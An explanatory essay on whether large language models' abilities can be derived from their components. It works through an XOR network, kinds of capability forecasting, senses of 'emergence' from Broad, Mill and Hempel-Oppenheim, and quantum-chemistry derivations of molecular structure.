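# Can the abilities of large trained models be predicted from their components, or must they be found by testing?

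## What would it mean to derive a model's abilities from its parts?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most of the program consists of billions of numbers, which an automatic procedure adjusted while it ran the program over a very large body of writing. Such models translate, write computer code, prove theorems and find security holes in software. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the abilities of a new model as "discovered, not designed". Developers can name every arithmetic operation involved, but they mostly learn what a new model can do by giving it tasks and scoring the results.

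How far derivation could replace testing depends on what counts as a part, what counts as an ability, and what information the person doing the deriving may use.

### Parts and training

The smallest working part of a neural network is a unit. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds up the products, adds another number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, *Speech and Language Processing*). A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or relu, which returns its input when that input is positive and 0 otherwise. Without a nonlinear function like this, a stack of units would collapse into a single weighted sum.

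Units are arranged in layers, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. A network's architecture is its fixed design, which consists of the layers, their connections and the operations they perform. The weights, which in this report include the biases, are the numbers that training adjusts. Most of today's language models use an architecture called the transformer, which has extra operations for carrying information from one position in a text to another. These operations also consist of multiplication, addition and a few fixed functions.

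Training starts from random weights. The procedure feeds the network a passage, compares its prediction with the actual next piece of text, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Loss is the average error: the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next piece, averaged over a large amount of text. The exponential of the loss is the perplexity, which is easier to picture. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely continuations, and its loss is about 2.3.

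Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives about 3·10²³ operations for the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, and 2.5·10²⁴ for Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion. After training a model to predict text, developers train it further in a stage called post-training, for instance on examples of instructions carried out properly, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others.

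### What counts as an ability

People care about how well a language model does on downstream tasks, not about its loss. Downstream tasks are those on which someone scores the model, such as answering exam questions or repairing a program, as distinct from the text prediction it was trained on. A capability is more general than a score on one such test. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines it formally using a range of queries, a range of prompts in which to wrap them, and a measure of success. A model has the capability if its average success across the queries and prompts is significantly above a baseline and remains so under small changes of wording.

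The prompts are part of the definition, and this has consequences. The same weights may fail at a problem posed bare and succeed when the prompt contains two solved examples or asks for intermediate steps. Developers call the search for such help elicitation, and it can also involve tools or further training. *The Master Key Hypothesis* accordingly separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which the model would need more training to acquire. So a claim that a model "can do" something is incomplete until it comes with conditions of prompting, tools and effort. (Philosophers who have analysed the notion add that even reliable success may not be enough, if for example the model has memorised the answers.)

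To derive an ability, then, is to reach a justified claim about that average from some stated body of information, without simply measuring it.

### A network of two units

The smallest interesting case has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. The network has two units and a final step that combines them:

relu(x1 + x2) − 2·relu(x1 + x2 − 1)

Its ability is to report whether exactly one of the inputs is 1, a function that logicians call exclusive or, or XOR.

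| x1, x2 | First unit: relu(x1 + x2) | Second unit: relu(x1 + x2 − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Neither unit computes XOR alone. The first counts the ones, and the second detects the case where both inputs are 1. No single unit can compute XOR with any choice of weights, a result that Jurafsky and Martin credit to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who proved it in 1969. Suppose a unit with weights w1 and w2 and bias b gave a positive total for only the inputs 1, 0 and 0, 1. Then w1 + b and w2 + b would both be positive, so their sum, w1 + w2 + 2b, would be positive too. But the input 0, 0 requires b to be zero or less, and the input 1, 1 requires w1 + w2 + b to be zero or less, so the same sum would also have to be zero or less, and no weights and bias can satisfy all four conditions.

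We can establish that the two-unit network has the ability either by trying all four inputs, as in the table, or by algebra, with s standing for x1 + x2. When s is at most 1, the second unit gives 0 and the output is s. When s is 1 or more, the output is s − 2(s − 1), which is 2 − s. So the output is 0, 1 and 0 when s is 0, 1 and 2 respectively.

The algebra is useful when there are many inputs, though it hardly seems worth the trouble with four. For n inputs, the task "exactly one is 1" needs one more unit, because the network above gives −1 when three inputs are 1. The formula relu(s) − 2·relu(s − 1) + relu(s − 2), where s is now the sum of all n inputs, gives 0 when s is 0, 1 when s is 1, and s − 2(s − 1) + (s − 2), which is 0, for every larger s. This proof is the same length for any n, whereas testing every case means checking a table of 2ⁿ rows. At n = 30 the table has about a billion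 rows, which a computer can still check. At n = 100 it has about 1.3·10³⁰, and a machine that checked a billion rows a second would need some 40 trillion years.

A tester can try a sample instead, but a sample supports a weaker claim. Someone could add a fourth unit to the network that gives 1 on a single chosen string of a hundred digits and 0 on every other, which makes the answer wrong on that string alone. A billion random trials would almost certainly miss the change, but anyone reading the weights would see the extra unit at once. The two methods can also be combined. Once the algebra has shown that the output depends only on s, a tester needs 101 trials, one for each value s can take, instead of 2¹⁰⁰.

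Both routes are hard to apply to language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces of text, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts a thousand pieces long, so nobody will ever fill in the table. Jurafsky and Martin point out that they stipulated the weights in their XOR example, whereas a real network learns them. The algebra would therefore have to work with billions of learned weights and no record of what each one does. It would also need a statement to prove that is as precise as "exactly one input is 1", and "writes good summaries" is not.

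### Five kinds of prediction

People who say that a model's abilities can or cannot be predicted may mean any of five kinds of prediction, which differ in the evidence they allow.

| Kind of prediction | What the forecaster may use | What the forecaster may not use |
|---|---|---|
| From the recipe, before training | Architecture, training data and method, planned compute and post-training | Any trained weights or any measurement of the model |
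| From smaller models | The recipe, plus the scores of smaller models built in the same way | Anything measured on the large model |
| From loss | The large model's loss, measured or forecast, and the relation between loss and task scores in earlier models | The large model's scores on the task |
| From the finished weights | Every weight, and the values inside the network on inputs of the reader's choosing | The model's overall score on the task |
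| By running the model | Its outputs on the inputs tried | Its outputs on all the others |

Predicting from the recipe is the most ambitious of these, as the two-unit network shows. If its architecture and both units stay the same and only the numbers in the final step change, the network computes "exactly one" with 1 and −2, "at least one" with 1 and −1, and "both" with 0 and 1. The design allows all three, and the weights determine which one it computes. The developers of a large model choose the design and the training procedure but not the weights. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Dario Amodei, who heads the developer Anthropic, compares the work to growing a plant, in that developers set the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the mechanisms form from these in ways they understand poorly. A complete recipe, including the order of the data and the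 random starting numbers, would in principle fix the weights, but the obvious way to work them out is to carry out the training, so a prediction from the recipe is useful only if it takes less work than that.

Predicting a model's abilities from smaller models doesn't require understanding its mechanism. The forecaster trains a series of small models, fits a curve to their results and extends it. If the curve relates size, data or compute to loss or task scores, researchers call it a scaling law. Loss has proved fairly predictable this way, but predicting a particular ability from loss is risky, because loss is an average over all text. Suppose that one word in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a model goes from hopeless to perfect at sums, so that its loss on those words falls from 4 to 0. Its average loss falls by only 0.00004 as a result, which would be hard to see in the loss curve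 despite the large improvement in arithmetic.

Reading the weights, by contrast, could in principle yield a guarantee, as it did for the toy network, but that guarantee would cover one finished model and would not by itself extend to the next. Running the model is also a form of prediction, though people seldom call it that, because a score on five hundred questions is useful in practice only as a forecast of how the model will do on questions it hasn't yet been asked.

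So failure at one of these is only weak evidence about the others. If a forecaster's curve misses an ability, that shows a limit of forecasting from curves, but someone who could read the weights might still see the ability clearly.

### Three senses of "emergent"

Much of the confusion between these undertakings comes from the word "emergent". Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, counted at least four uses of it in research on language models. Some writers apply it to what a model was not explicitly trained for, while others apply it to nearly the opposite, what the model learned from its training data. The question of derivability requires distinguishing three senses.

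In the scale sense, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Wei and colleagues introduced this definition for language models in 2022, adding that such abilities could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls it the most used definition in academic work. As CSET notes, the formal wording doesn't require an ability to be sudden or unpredictable, although the paper relies on both. By that wording, XOR is emergent, because a network of one unit gets at most three of the four inputs right and a network of two gets all four. Yet the ability can be derived completely in a few lines of algebra. Researchers separately dispute whether the jumps that Wei and colleagues reported in real models are genuine or result from how they were scored.

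An ability is also called emergent if the developers did not explicitly train the model for it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, where they report that the skill of Anthropic's model at exploiting software flaws "emerged as a downstream consequence" of general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. CSET goes further and regards every ability of a neural network as emergent, since people design only the structure and the training algorithm. Rogers and Luccioni question this usage. If it means that the training data held nothing relevant to the ability, they argue, then nobody has shown a single case, because no one has a method for tracing an output back to all the text that might have supported it. If it means only that the developers did not know what was in their data, it describes the developers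 rather than the model. That seems right, but neither meaning is relevant to forecasting. A company might never train for a skill and still use the trend from one model to the next to predict quite well when it will appear.

The complexity scientists Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that very little of what this literature calls emergence fits any technical sense of the word. In their field, a system shows emergence when it can be described in a new and much shorter way at a larger scale, whether or not it changes suddenly. For example, a fluid can be described without tracking its molecules.

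In the remaining sense, which is the oldest and by far the strongest, a property of a whole is emergent if nobody could deduce it from the parts, however much they knew and however well they calculated. The philosopher C. D. Broad held in 1925 that some properties "cannot, even in theory, be deduced" in this way (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Emergent Properties*). In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls this sense strong emergence and distinguishes it from a whole merely having a property that none of its parts has, which he observes is true of XOR gates and filing cabinets.

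CSET sets strong emergence aside for neural networks in a footnote, which is surely correct for a model's outputs. Given the weights, the input and any random numbers used in choosing among likely words, the output follows by arithmetic. Deriving an ability takes slightly more, because success often depends on things outside the network, such as the machine that runs a program or the readers of a summary. Those facts can be added to the premises without a new law about networks. The designers wrote the rule by which a network's parts combine, so nobody had to discover it by watching finished networks, as Broad thought chemists had to do with compounds.

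## Why did C. D. Broad think some properties must be observed to be known?

In the 1920s, mechanist biologists held that a living body is an arrangement of ordinary matter obeying ordinary laws, while vitalists held that it is something more. In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, a chapter of *The Mind and Its Place in Nature*, Broad (1925) complained that neither side had made its meaning clear. He also thought the question should have come up long before anyone got to living things, since substances that react chemically already behave very differently from billiard balls. If nobody can work out the behaviour of a compound from its elements, the biologists' puzzle is one case of a general one. John Stuart Mill had made the same point about chemistry some eighty years earlier.

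### Mill and Lloyd Morgan

In *Of the Composition of Causes*, Mill sorted causes by what happens when they act together. If one force drives a body north and another drives it east, the body ends up in the same place as if they had acted one after the other. Each force has its full effect, so anyone who knows the separate effects can add them. Mill called this the composition of causes, and thought it explained why mechanics is a deductive science. Effects don't add this way in chemistry. Water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and chemists had to try a new combination to learn what it would produce. Mill called the new laws that apply in such cases "heteropathic".

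Mill did not conclude that chemistry would always be like this. Some constant relation other than a sum might connect a compound's properties with those of its elements, and John Dalton's law of definite proportions had already supplied one for quantities. Mill also saw that adding more of one cause can change the kind of effect. A certain amount of heat might make a body expand, twice as much melt it and three times as much decompose it, and there is no ratio between these effects.

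The word "emergent" came from G. H. Lewes, who contrasted it with "resultant", and Conwy Lloyd Morgan made it popular. Morgan (1921) wrote in *Emergence* that when carbon combines with sulphur, the weight of the carbon bisulphide is a resultant, which a chemist could have worked out before anyone had made the compound. Other properties of the compound are emergents, which nobody could have predicted before the first instance. Morgan anticipated the objection that people learn about weights from experience too, and answered it by imagining three levels of events, A, B and C, each with a kind of relation that the levels below lack. Someone whose whole experience came from level B could not predict the character of level C, because the relations it depends on would not exist yet. This assumes the point in dispute, that nobody could work out the effects of a new relation from the old ones, and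 Morgan himself called it a hypothesis. His argument needed a precise account of what the predictor is allowed to know.

### The definition

Broad first put aside theories that explain life by a special ingredient, such as the "entelechy" some vitalists believed in. Nobody had isolated an entelechy, or moved one from a living man into a corpse to see whether it revived. According to the remaining theories, the same ingredients behave differently when arranged differently, but proponents of these theories disagree about what follows from that.

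Broad considers a whole made of constituents A, B and C standing in a relation R, which he writes R(A, B, C). Mechanists and emergentists agree that all wholes of this kind share certain characteristic properties, and that A, B and C can also occur in wholes of other kinds. Emergentists also claim, and mechanists deny, that the characteristic properties of R(A, B, C) cannot be deduced, "even in theory", from the most complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in wholes of other kinds.

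Broad says that silver and chlorine completely determine the properties of silver chloride. Whatever has those elements in that structure has those properties, and nothing else does. He did not think that anything besides the parts and their arrangement is at work, only that the properties of the whole cannot be inferred from the parts. The definition excludes only evidence from wholes of the same form, and a chemist who has that evidence from handling silver chloride can predict how the next sample will behave.

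### Two taps, a clock and silver chloride

Broad's argument begins with a water tank fed by two taps. Suppose one tap alone delivers four litres a minute and the other alone delivers six. It does not follow logically that both together deliver ten. If they draw on the same pipe, each may run more slowly when the other is open. Or one may run hot and the other cold, in which case each delivers what it did before but the water changes volume when it mixes. So predicting how a whole will behave always requires two independent pieces of information: how the parts behave separately, and the rule by which those behaviours combine. Broad called this rule a law of composition.

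The same holds in mechanics, where the way causes combine looks most like common sense. When two forces act on a particle at an angle to each other, the resulting motion is the vector sum of the motions each would have caused alone. Physicists learned this by experiment, and the laws of the separate forces do not imply it. It is also not a sum in the everyday sense, since a velocity of 5 miles an hour does not literally contain velocities of 3 and 4 miles an hour at right angles to each other. Broad concluded that anyone who seems to predict a whole from its parts alone is also assuming, without saying so, that a law of composition they found by examining other wholes will fit this one.

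The assumption is safe for a clock. A man who has never seen a clock can predict how one will run if he has the plan and has learned about springs and rigid bodies from other objects. Silver chloride seemed different to Broad because chemists had no such assumption to rely on. He called the law connecting it with silver and chlorine "unique and ultimate", meaning that it was not an instance of a general law covering all compounds and did not result from combining a law about silver compounds with a law about chlorine compounds. Chemists could discover it only by studying silver chloride, and could apply it only to other samples of silver chloride. Broad qualified all of this with "so far as we know".

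### Orders of things and the laws between them

Broad then generalised by supposing that the world contains orders of things, such as elements, compounds and living bodies, and that the members of each order consist of members of the one below. An intra-ordinal law connects properties of the same order, such as two features of living bodies. A trans-ordinal law connects adjacent orders. Under such a law, lower-order things in a certain arrangement make up a higher-order thing with a certain property, and this fact has no further derivation. The properties of a higher-order thing fall into three classes, which Broad illustrated with living bodies.

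| Class of property | Do lower orders have it? | Could one deduce it from laws seen at lower orders? | Broad's illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimate characteristic | No | No | Reproduction, perhaps |
| Reducible characteristic | No | Yes, in theory | Much of the beating of the heart |
| Ordinally neutral property | Yes | Lower orders already show it | Mass, conservation of energy |

A new property is not necessarily emergent in Broad's sense. The heartbeat in the middle row is new with living bodies, since chemicals in a jar do not beat, but it may still follow from chemistry, mechanics and the structure of the body.

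Broad saw nothing mystical in a trans-ordinal law. Once people have discovered it, they can use it to guide experiments, make predictions and control things, as they can with any law. Its one peculiarity is that they can't discover it until they observe an instance of the higher order.

### The mathematical archangel

A deduction can be possible "in theory" but too long for anyone to carry out. To set that difficulty aside, Broad replaced the physicist Ernest Rutherford with a "mathematical archangel", who can do any calculation and see the structure of atoms as easily as people see haystacks. If chemistry is mechanistic, the archangel can deduce how every element and compound will behave without needing a sample. If it is emergent, he cannot predict the properties of silver chloride without having observed some, and neither can a human chemist. Broad considered even overwhelming mathematical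 difficulty a "trivial qualification" for his purpose, and imagining the archangel leaves only the question of what can be deduced from what.

Broad thought that if all of chemistry were mechanistic, the archangel could deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen form ammonia, with three hydrogen atoms to each nitrogen atom, and that ammonia is a gas that dissolves readily in water. He could also deduce what it does to the lining of the nose and the olfactory nerves. But he still could not know that these changes come with a smell, or with that particular smell, unless someone told him or he had smelled it himself. To support this, Broad compared colours with motions. Anyone can conceive of a motion nobody has ever seen by choosing a direction and a speed, but thinking about colour in general would never give a person the idea of sky-blue.

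Broad was certain of emergence only for laws connecting physical events with sensory qualities. For chemistry and for bodily processes such as breathing, he claimed that emergence was possible and that nobody could positively prove it. He eventually preferred the emergent view of life, but for a reason that has little to do with deduction. He argued that every known machine goes back to a designer, so a biologist who regards organisms as machines should believe in a God who built the first ones. Few readers will find that persuasive now, since it leaves out natural selection.

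### The objections

Several early critics said that Broad had no good grounds for treating mechanics and chemistry differently. Hilbert and Sartenaer, in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, trace this objection through Charles Baylis, Walter Stace and Arthur Pap, who wrote between 1929 and 1952. People learn the laws of motion from experience with moving things, just as they learn the laws of chemistry from experience with chemicals, so the critics saw no reason to call only chemistry emergent. The objection works against anyone who thinks that the paths of billiard balls can be known without experience. Hilbert and Sartenaer read Broad in roughly that way, but his passage on the two forces contradicts their reading. As Kistler correctly says in *The Material Mind*, Broad thought both kinds of law were empirical and differed in whether they follow from more general laws.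 The laws therefore still differ in how widely they apply. A physicist can apply the vector sum to a machine nobody has built, while the law of silver chloride applies only to silver chloride. This difference is real but more modest than the one the critics attacked, and a new general theory could remove it.

Hempel and Oppenheim pressed this last point in 1948, arguing that it makes no sense to ask whether a property is emergent until one has specified three things. The first is what counts as a part. The volume of a brick wall may follow by addition from the volumes of its bricks, but it does not follow from the volumes of its molecules. The second is which attributes of the parts the predictor may use. Kurt Grelling had pointed out to them that if hydrogen's properties include forming a transparent liquid with oxygen, then the transparency of water follows immediately and nothing is ever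 emergent. The third is the theory available. Even the weight of a water molecule follows from the weights of its atoms only with the help of a law that weights add, which is an empirical generalisation and, as relativity showed, not quite true. A property is then emergent relative to a given theory, kind of part and set of attributes if it cannot be deduced, using that theory, from those attributes of the parts. A property that is emergent relative to today's theories may therefore be deducible from a later one.

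Broad already had an answer to Grelling, because his definition counts only what the parts do in isolation or in other kinds of whole. He discusses saying that silver has a "latent" property of forming silver chloride, and remarks that it makes no practical difference whether one says this or says that a law of composition is missing. He had no such answer about theories. He wanted a fact about silver chloride itself, but *The Stanford Encyclopedia*'s entry *Emergent Properties* observes that he used a test of what people can know to identify something he took to be independent of their knowledge.

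Hempel and Oppenheim's best example is germanium. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used regularities among the known elements to predict it, and he correctly stated several of its properties and those of some of its compounds. Nobody discovered it until 1886. Broad had written that it was useless to compare compounds with their elements to find a law that would predict the properties of any compound, which was too sweeping even when he published it. Later in the chapter he allows that chemists can find laws for some properties by holding a structure fixed and replacing chlorine with bromine or iodine, provided that they study the compounds. Mendeleev's method was much closer to that than to deduction, because he knew nothing about the inside of atoms and worked from a pattern among substances that people had already examined. It is therefore possible to predict a property nobody has observed without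 deducing it from the parts.

Nagel (1961), in *The Structure of Science*, objected that properties cannot be deduced at all, because only statements follow from other statements, and a conclusion cannot contain a term that its premises lack. He argued that this removes the contrast with the clock. Mechanics predicts how the clock's hands move but not its temperature or magnetism, so those properties are emergent relative to mechanics and stop being so once theories of heat and magnetism are added. Likewise, the archangel cannot derive the smell of ammonia from a chemistry that has no term for smells. The logic is correct, but it shifts the problem to how anyone could learn the missing premise. A premise linking nerves to smells would allow the deduction, and Nagel's rule about terms does not settle Broad's claim that nobody could arrive at such a premise without having smelled something.

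However, Nagel also rejected the common reply that "emergent" is just a name for ignorance. If a statement does not follow from certain premises, finding better premises later does not make it follow from the original ones.

Broad conceded that, within the physical world, it is always possible that apparently emergent laws reflect our imperfect knowledge of microscopic structure or our "mathematical incompetence". Kistler takes this as an admission that any particular claim of emergence might be mistaken, and not as agreement that emergence is relative to what people know. That seems the natural reading, but it means that no number of failed deductions can establish a trans-ordinal law about physical behaviour.

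Other critics found the doctrine incoherent or harmful. Stephen Pepper argued in 1926 that emergents either depend wholly on their base, and so add nothing to it, or are independent of it, which is a return to dualism. Hempel and Oppenheim thought that belief in absolute unpredictability encouraged a resignation "stifling for scientific research". Broad could fairly reply that chemistry had made great progress long before anyone could try to derive it from electrons. He thought mechanism was useful as a working assumption because even failed attempts at reduction teach people a good deal about the details, but that people who take the ideal too seriously tend to over-simplify and ignore awkward facts. Historians still disagree over whether such criticism or quantum mechanics did more to end the movement.

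### Applying the test to a trained network

Broad never considered artificial neural networks, so the application that follows is an analysis using his test and not a claim of his.

Let the parts be a network's units, each with its weights, and let R be the way the architecture connects them. The law of composition is that each unit's output becomes an input to the units it feeds. Given the finished weights, a prompt and any random numbers used in choosing words, the archangel can work out the entire output without having seen this network run, or any other of its size. He can also average over a vast range of prompts, so with a rule for scoring he can deduce an ability, just as a man with the plan of a clock can deduce how it will behave.

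Nothing observable that the XOR network does requires a trans-ordinal law. Its ability to compute XOR is what Broad called a reducible characteristic, because no single unit has it but it follows from two units and their connections. Networks also have properties that Broad called ordinally neutral, which their units share. For example, the graph of one relu unit consists of flat pieces joined at a crease, and the graph of any network built only from relu units and weighted sums also consists of flat pieces, though it may have more of them.

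The XOR network also shows how Broad's test differs from Mill's. Its second unit gives 0 when only x1 or only x2 is 1, but gives 1 when both are. The joint effect is not the sum of the separate effects, so Mill's composition of causes fails even in a network of two units, although the result is easy to deduce. A network's nonlinearity is therefore no reason to think its behaviour is emergent in the strong sense.

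To predict an ability that depends on people, such as writing funny jokes, the archangel would need to know the readers' brains as well as the model's weights. He could then predict who laughs and what score each reader writes down. On Broad's view he could not foresee what being amused is like, but he would not need to know that to predict the scores.

The archangel's position is very different if he has only smaller models to go on. A small model is usually a separate whole made from similar parts rather than a part of the large one, so its scores help only if some law connects size with score and still holds at the larger size. Suppose he has seen the XOR scores of every possible one-unit network but knows nothing about how units work or connect. The best score is three inputs out of four, and nothing in the scores implies that two units can get all four right. His mathematical gifts don't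 help, because he has nothing to calculate with. Broad's emergentist says that a law of composition "which has manifested itself at lower levels" is missing. Here the law may just not be visible yet in the small models, much as someone who had only ever warmed a solid slightly would have no reason to expect it to melt.

| What the archangel receives | Can he deduce the large model's score? | What he lacks |
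|---|---|---|
| The finished weights, the task and the scoring rule | Yes | Nothing |
| The task, the scoring rule and the complete training recipe, including the order of the data and the random starting numbers | Yes, by working through the training | Nothing |
| The same recipe without the starting numbers | Only how scores would be spread over all possible starts | The numbers the developers happened to draw |
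| Only the scores of smaller models | No | A law relating size to score that holds at the larger size |

The last row describes emergence relative to a body of evidence, as Hempel and Oppenheim understood it. It is not emergence in Broad's sense, because the difficulty disappears once someone provides the weights.

What a unit learns in training depends on the units trained with it, just as the flow from each of the two taps depends on the other when they share a pipe. A single unit trained alone on XOR gets at most three of the four cases right, but when two are trained together, one may learn to count the ones while the other learns to detect the case where both inputs are 1. The archangel can work this out because he knows the rule by which training changes the weights. For a human researcher, studying components trained separately may reveal little about what they would have become together.

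Unlike Broad's archangel, developers have limited mathematical ability, so the mathematical difficulty he called trivial is a large part of their problem. He remarked that chemists and physiologists are "forced in practice to behave as if" the things they study had emergent properties, whatever the ultimate truth. A developer who tests a new model to find out what it can do is in the same situation, though the developer lacks time and readable weights rather than a law. Whether running the model should itself count as a deduction is a separate question. Developers can still use Mendeleev's method, and forecasting from smaller models resembles it. But his unknown element had known neighbours on both sides, silicon above it in the table and tin below, while a model larger than any yet trained has known neighbours on only one side.

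## Were chemistry and bulk matter derived from particle physics?

Broad published his argument about compounds in 1925. Two years later, two physicists explained why two hydrogen atoms bond, using only electrical forces and the new quantum mechanics. Chemists have since calculated much more this way, but they usually put some chemical knowledge into the calculation at the start, and philosophers still disagree about whether the result counts as a derivation.

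### The hydrogen molecule

Quantum mechanics describes a group of particles with a wavefunction, which determines the probability of finding the particles in any given set of positions. The Hamiltonian is the operator that represents the system's energy. For a molecule, it has a term for the motion of each nucleus and electron, and a term for the electrical attraction or repulsion between each pair of these particles. Solving the Schrödinger equation with a given Hamiltonian yields the system's possible steady states and their energies.

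In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London applied this to two hydrogen atoms. They held the nuclei, a and b, a distance R apart and started from the known solution for a single atom. With electron 1 around nucleus a and electron 2 around nucleus b, the natural wavefunction is the product a(1)b(2). Electrons are identical, though, so b(1)a(2) is just as good, and Heitler and London had to consider both the sum and the difference of these products. Measured from the energy of two separate atoms, the energies are:

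Sum: (J + K) / (1 + S²)

Difference: (J − K) / (1 − S²)

Here J is the electrical energy the atoms would have if each electron stayed with its own nucleus, K is an extra term that arises because the electrons are interchangeable, and S measures how much the two electron clouds overlap. Near the bond distance, K is negative and much larger in size than J, so the sum has less energy than two separate atoms and the difference has more. Calculating the sum's energy at many values of R gives a curve with a dip. The dip's position is the bond length, and its depth is the energy needed to pull the atoms apart.

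The method gives a bond length of 0.87 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and a depth of 3.14 electronvolts. The measured values are 0.74 and 4.75. These results aren't very accurate, but Heitler and London had put in no information about hydrogen molecules. Their treatment also explained why two helium atoms do not bond. In 1933 Hubert James and Albert Coolidge used a more flexible wavefunction and got a depth of 4.72 electronvolts.

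The rules Heitler and London used apply to any collection of nuclei and electrons, with corrections for relativity that matter in heavy atoms. They therefore apply to silver chloride, which Broad had thought obeyed a law of its own.

In 1929 Paul Dirac wrote that physicists completely knew the laws underlying the whole of chemistry, and that the only difficulty was that these laws led to "equations much too complicated to be soluble". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reduction and Emergence in Chemistry* presents this as typical of the view that chemistry is subordinate to physics. In his next sentence, which Hendry also quotes in *Prospects for Strong Emergence in Chemistry*, Dirac called for approximate methods that would explain the main features of complex systems without too much computation.

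A wavefunction for n electrons depends on 3n coordinates. Acetone has 32 electrons, so a table of its wavefunction with only ten values for each coordinate would have 10⁹⁶ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. People therefore have to use approximations, although Broad's archangel would not need them.

### When calculation corrected experiment

Methylene is a good test of whether chemists adjust their approximations until they get the answer they already know, because the best-known calculation and the best-known experiment disagreed for a decade.

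Methylene is a carbon atom bonded to two hydrogen atoms, and it reacts so readily that its shape is hard to measure. In 1960 J. M. Foster and S. F. Boys computed that the two bonds meet at an angle of 129 degrees in its lowest-energy state. A year later the spectroscopist Gerhard Herzberg concluded from the light the molecule absorbs that it was straight, or nearly so. By the late 1960s both experiments and pencil-and-paper theory favoured a straight molecule, according to a course handout from the University of Iceland. In 1970 Charles Bender and Henry Schaefer published a larger computation that gave 135.1 degrees. The same year, two groups measured methylene with a magnetic technique and found it bent at roughly 136 degrees. Herzberg reinterpreted the spectrum in 1971 and agreed that the molecule was bent.

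Calculation and experiment disagreed about methylene again in 1976, when an experiment put the energy gap between its two lowest electronic states at 19.5 kilocalories per mole and calculations gave about 11. The experimenters had misread part of their spectrum, and later measurements gave about 9.

Theorists have also predicted compounds that nobody had made, although Broad had thought that a chemist would need a sample first. In 2017 Hanyu Liu and colleagues used a computer search through possible crystal structures to predict that lanthanum and hydrogen, under about two million atmospheres of pressure, would form a compound with ten hydrogen atoms to each lanthanum atom. They also predicted that it would conduct electricity without resistance near room temperature. Experimenters made the compound, and by 2019 two groups had reported superconductivity in it at 250 to 260 kelvin, or around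 −20 °C.

### Two molecules with one Hamiltonian

Isomers are molecules made of the same atoms in different arrangements. Acetone and propionaldehyde each have three carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, but the oxygen is attached to the middle carbon in acetone and to an end carbon in propionaldehyde. They are different substances with different boiling points and reactions. Deriving their structures from physics runs into trouble as follows:

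1. To write down the Hamiltonian, a theorist lists the particles. Both molecules have 10 nuclei and 32 electrons, which gives 42 terms for motion and 861 terms for pairs.
2. The lists are identical, so acetone and propionaldehyde have the same Hamiltonian.
3. Nobody can solve the equation exactly, so the theorist uses the Born-Oppenheimer approximation. Even the lightest nucleus is more than 1,800 times as heavy as an electron and moves far more slowly. The theorist therefore treats the nuclei and electrons separately, holds the nuclei still in chosen positions and solves the equation for the electrons alone.
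4. To study acetone, the theorist chooses positions close to those that chemists have already established, and finds that the energy is lowest at the acetone arrangement and rises with small changes to it. Starting from the propionaldehyde arrangement gives the same kind of result for propionaldehyde.

The calculation confirms each structure once someone has proposed it. Hendry, a philosopher of chemistry, objects that the theorist has put in the crucial difference "by hand". Symmetry raises a related problem. The electrical force between two charges depends only on the distance between them, so the Hamiltonian of an isolated molecule has no preferred direction in space, but real molecules have lopsided shapes. Some come in left-handed and right-handed forms. Their lowest-energy solution is an equal combination of the two, yet chemists always find one or the other.

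Hendry concludes that the evidence for strong emergence in chemistry is at least as good as the evidence for reduction. In his view, molecules obey the laws of physics, but those laws leave several possibilities open, and the molecule's structure determines which one occurs. He compares the Schrödinger equation to the laws of thermodynamics, which hold everywhere but explain a particular system only when combined with other facts about it. He also cites the Woodward-Hoffmann rules, which chemists used to predict the outcomes of reactions successfully, but which came from simplified models that treated parts of the molecule as if quantum mechanics did not apply to them.

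Hendry's argument differs somewhat from Broad's. Broad assumed that the predictor knows the relation R, the arrangement of the parts, and asked whether the properties of the whole follow. A great many of acetone's properties do follow once the arrangement of its nuclei is given. Hendry asks why the nuclei have that arrangement, and predicting properties from the arrangement does not explain this.

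Scerri, in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry’s Views on Molecular Structure*, agrees that chemists normally assume structure rather than derive it, but thinks the burden of proof lies with anyone who infers emergence from this. He compares chemists to Niels Bohr, who had to assume in his early model of the atom that an electron's energy takes only certain values, and suggests that later developments might likewise make structure derivable. He also proposes a physical explanation, in which a newly formed molecule might be in a superposition, a state that combines all its possible isomers, until contact with its surroundings leaves just one. Scerri estimates that this process, called decoherence, takes around a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second.

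Franklin and Seifert, in *The Problem of Molecular Structure Just Is The Measurement Problem*, develop a similar reply but deny that decoherence is enough. They start from three claims, which the philosopher Tim Maudlin showed to be inconsistent:

- The wavefunction is a complete description of a system.
- It always changes according to a linear equation such as Schrödinger's.
- Measurements have definite outcomes.

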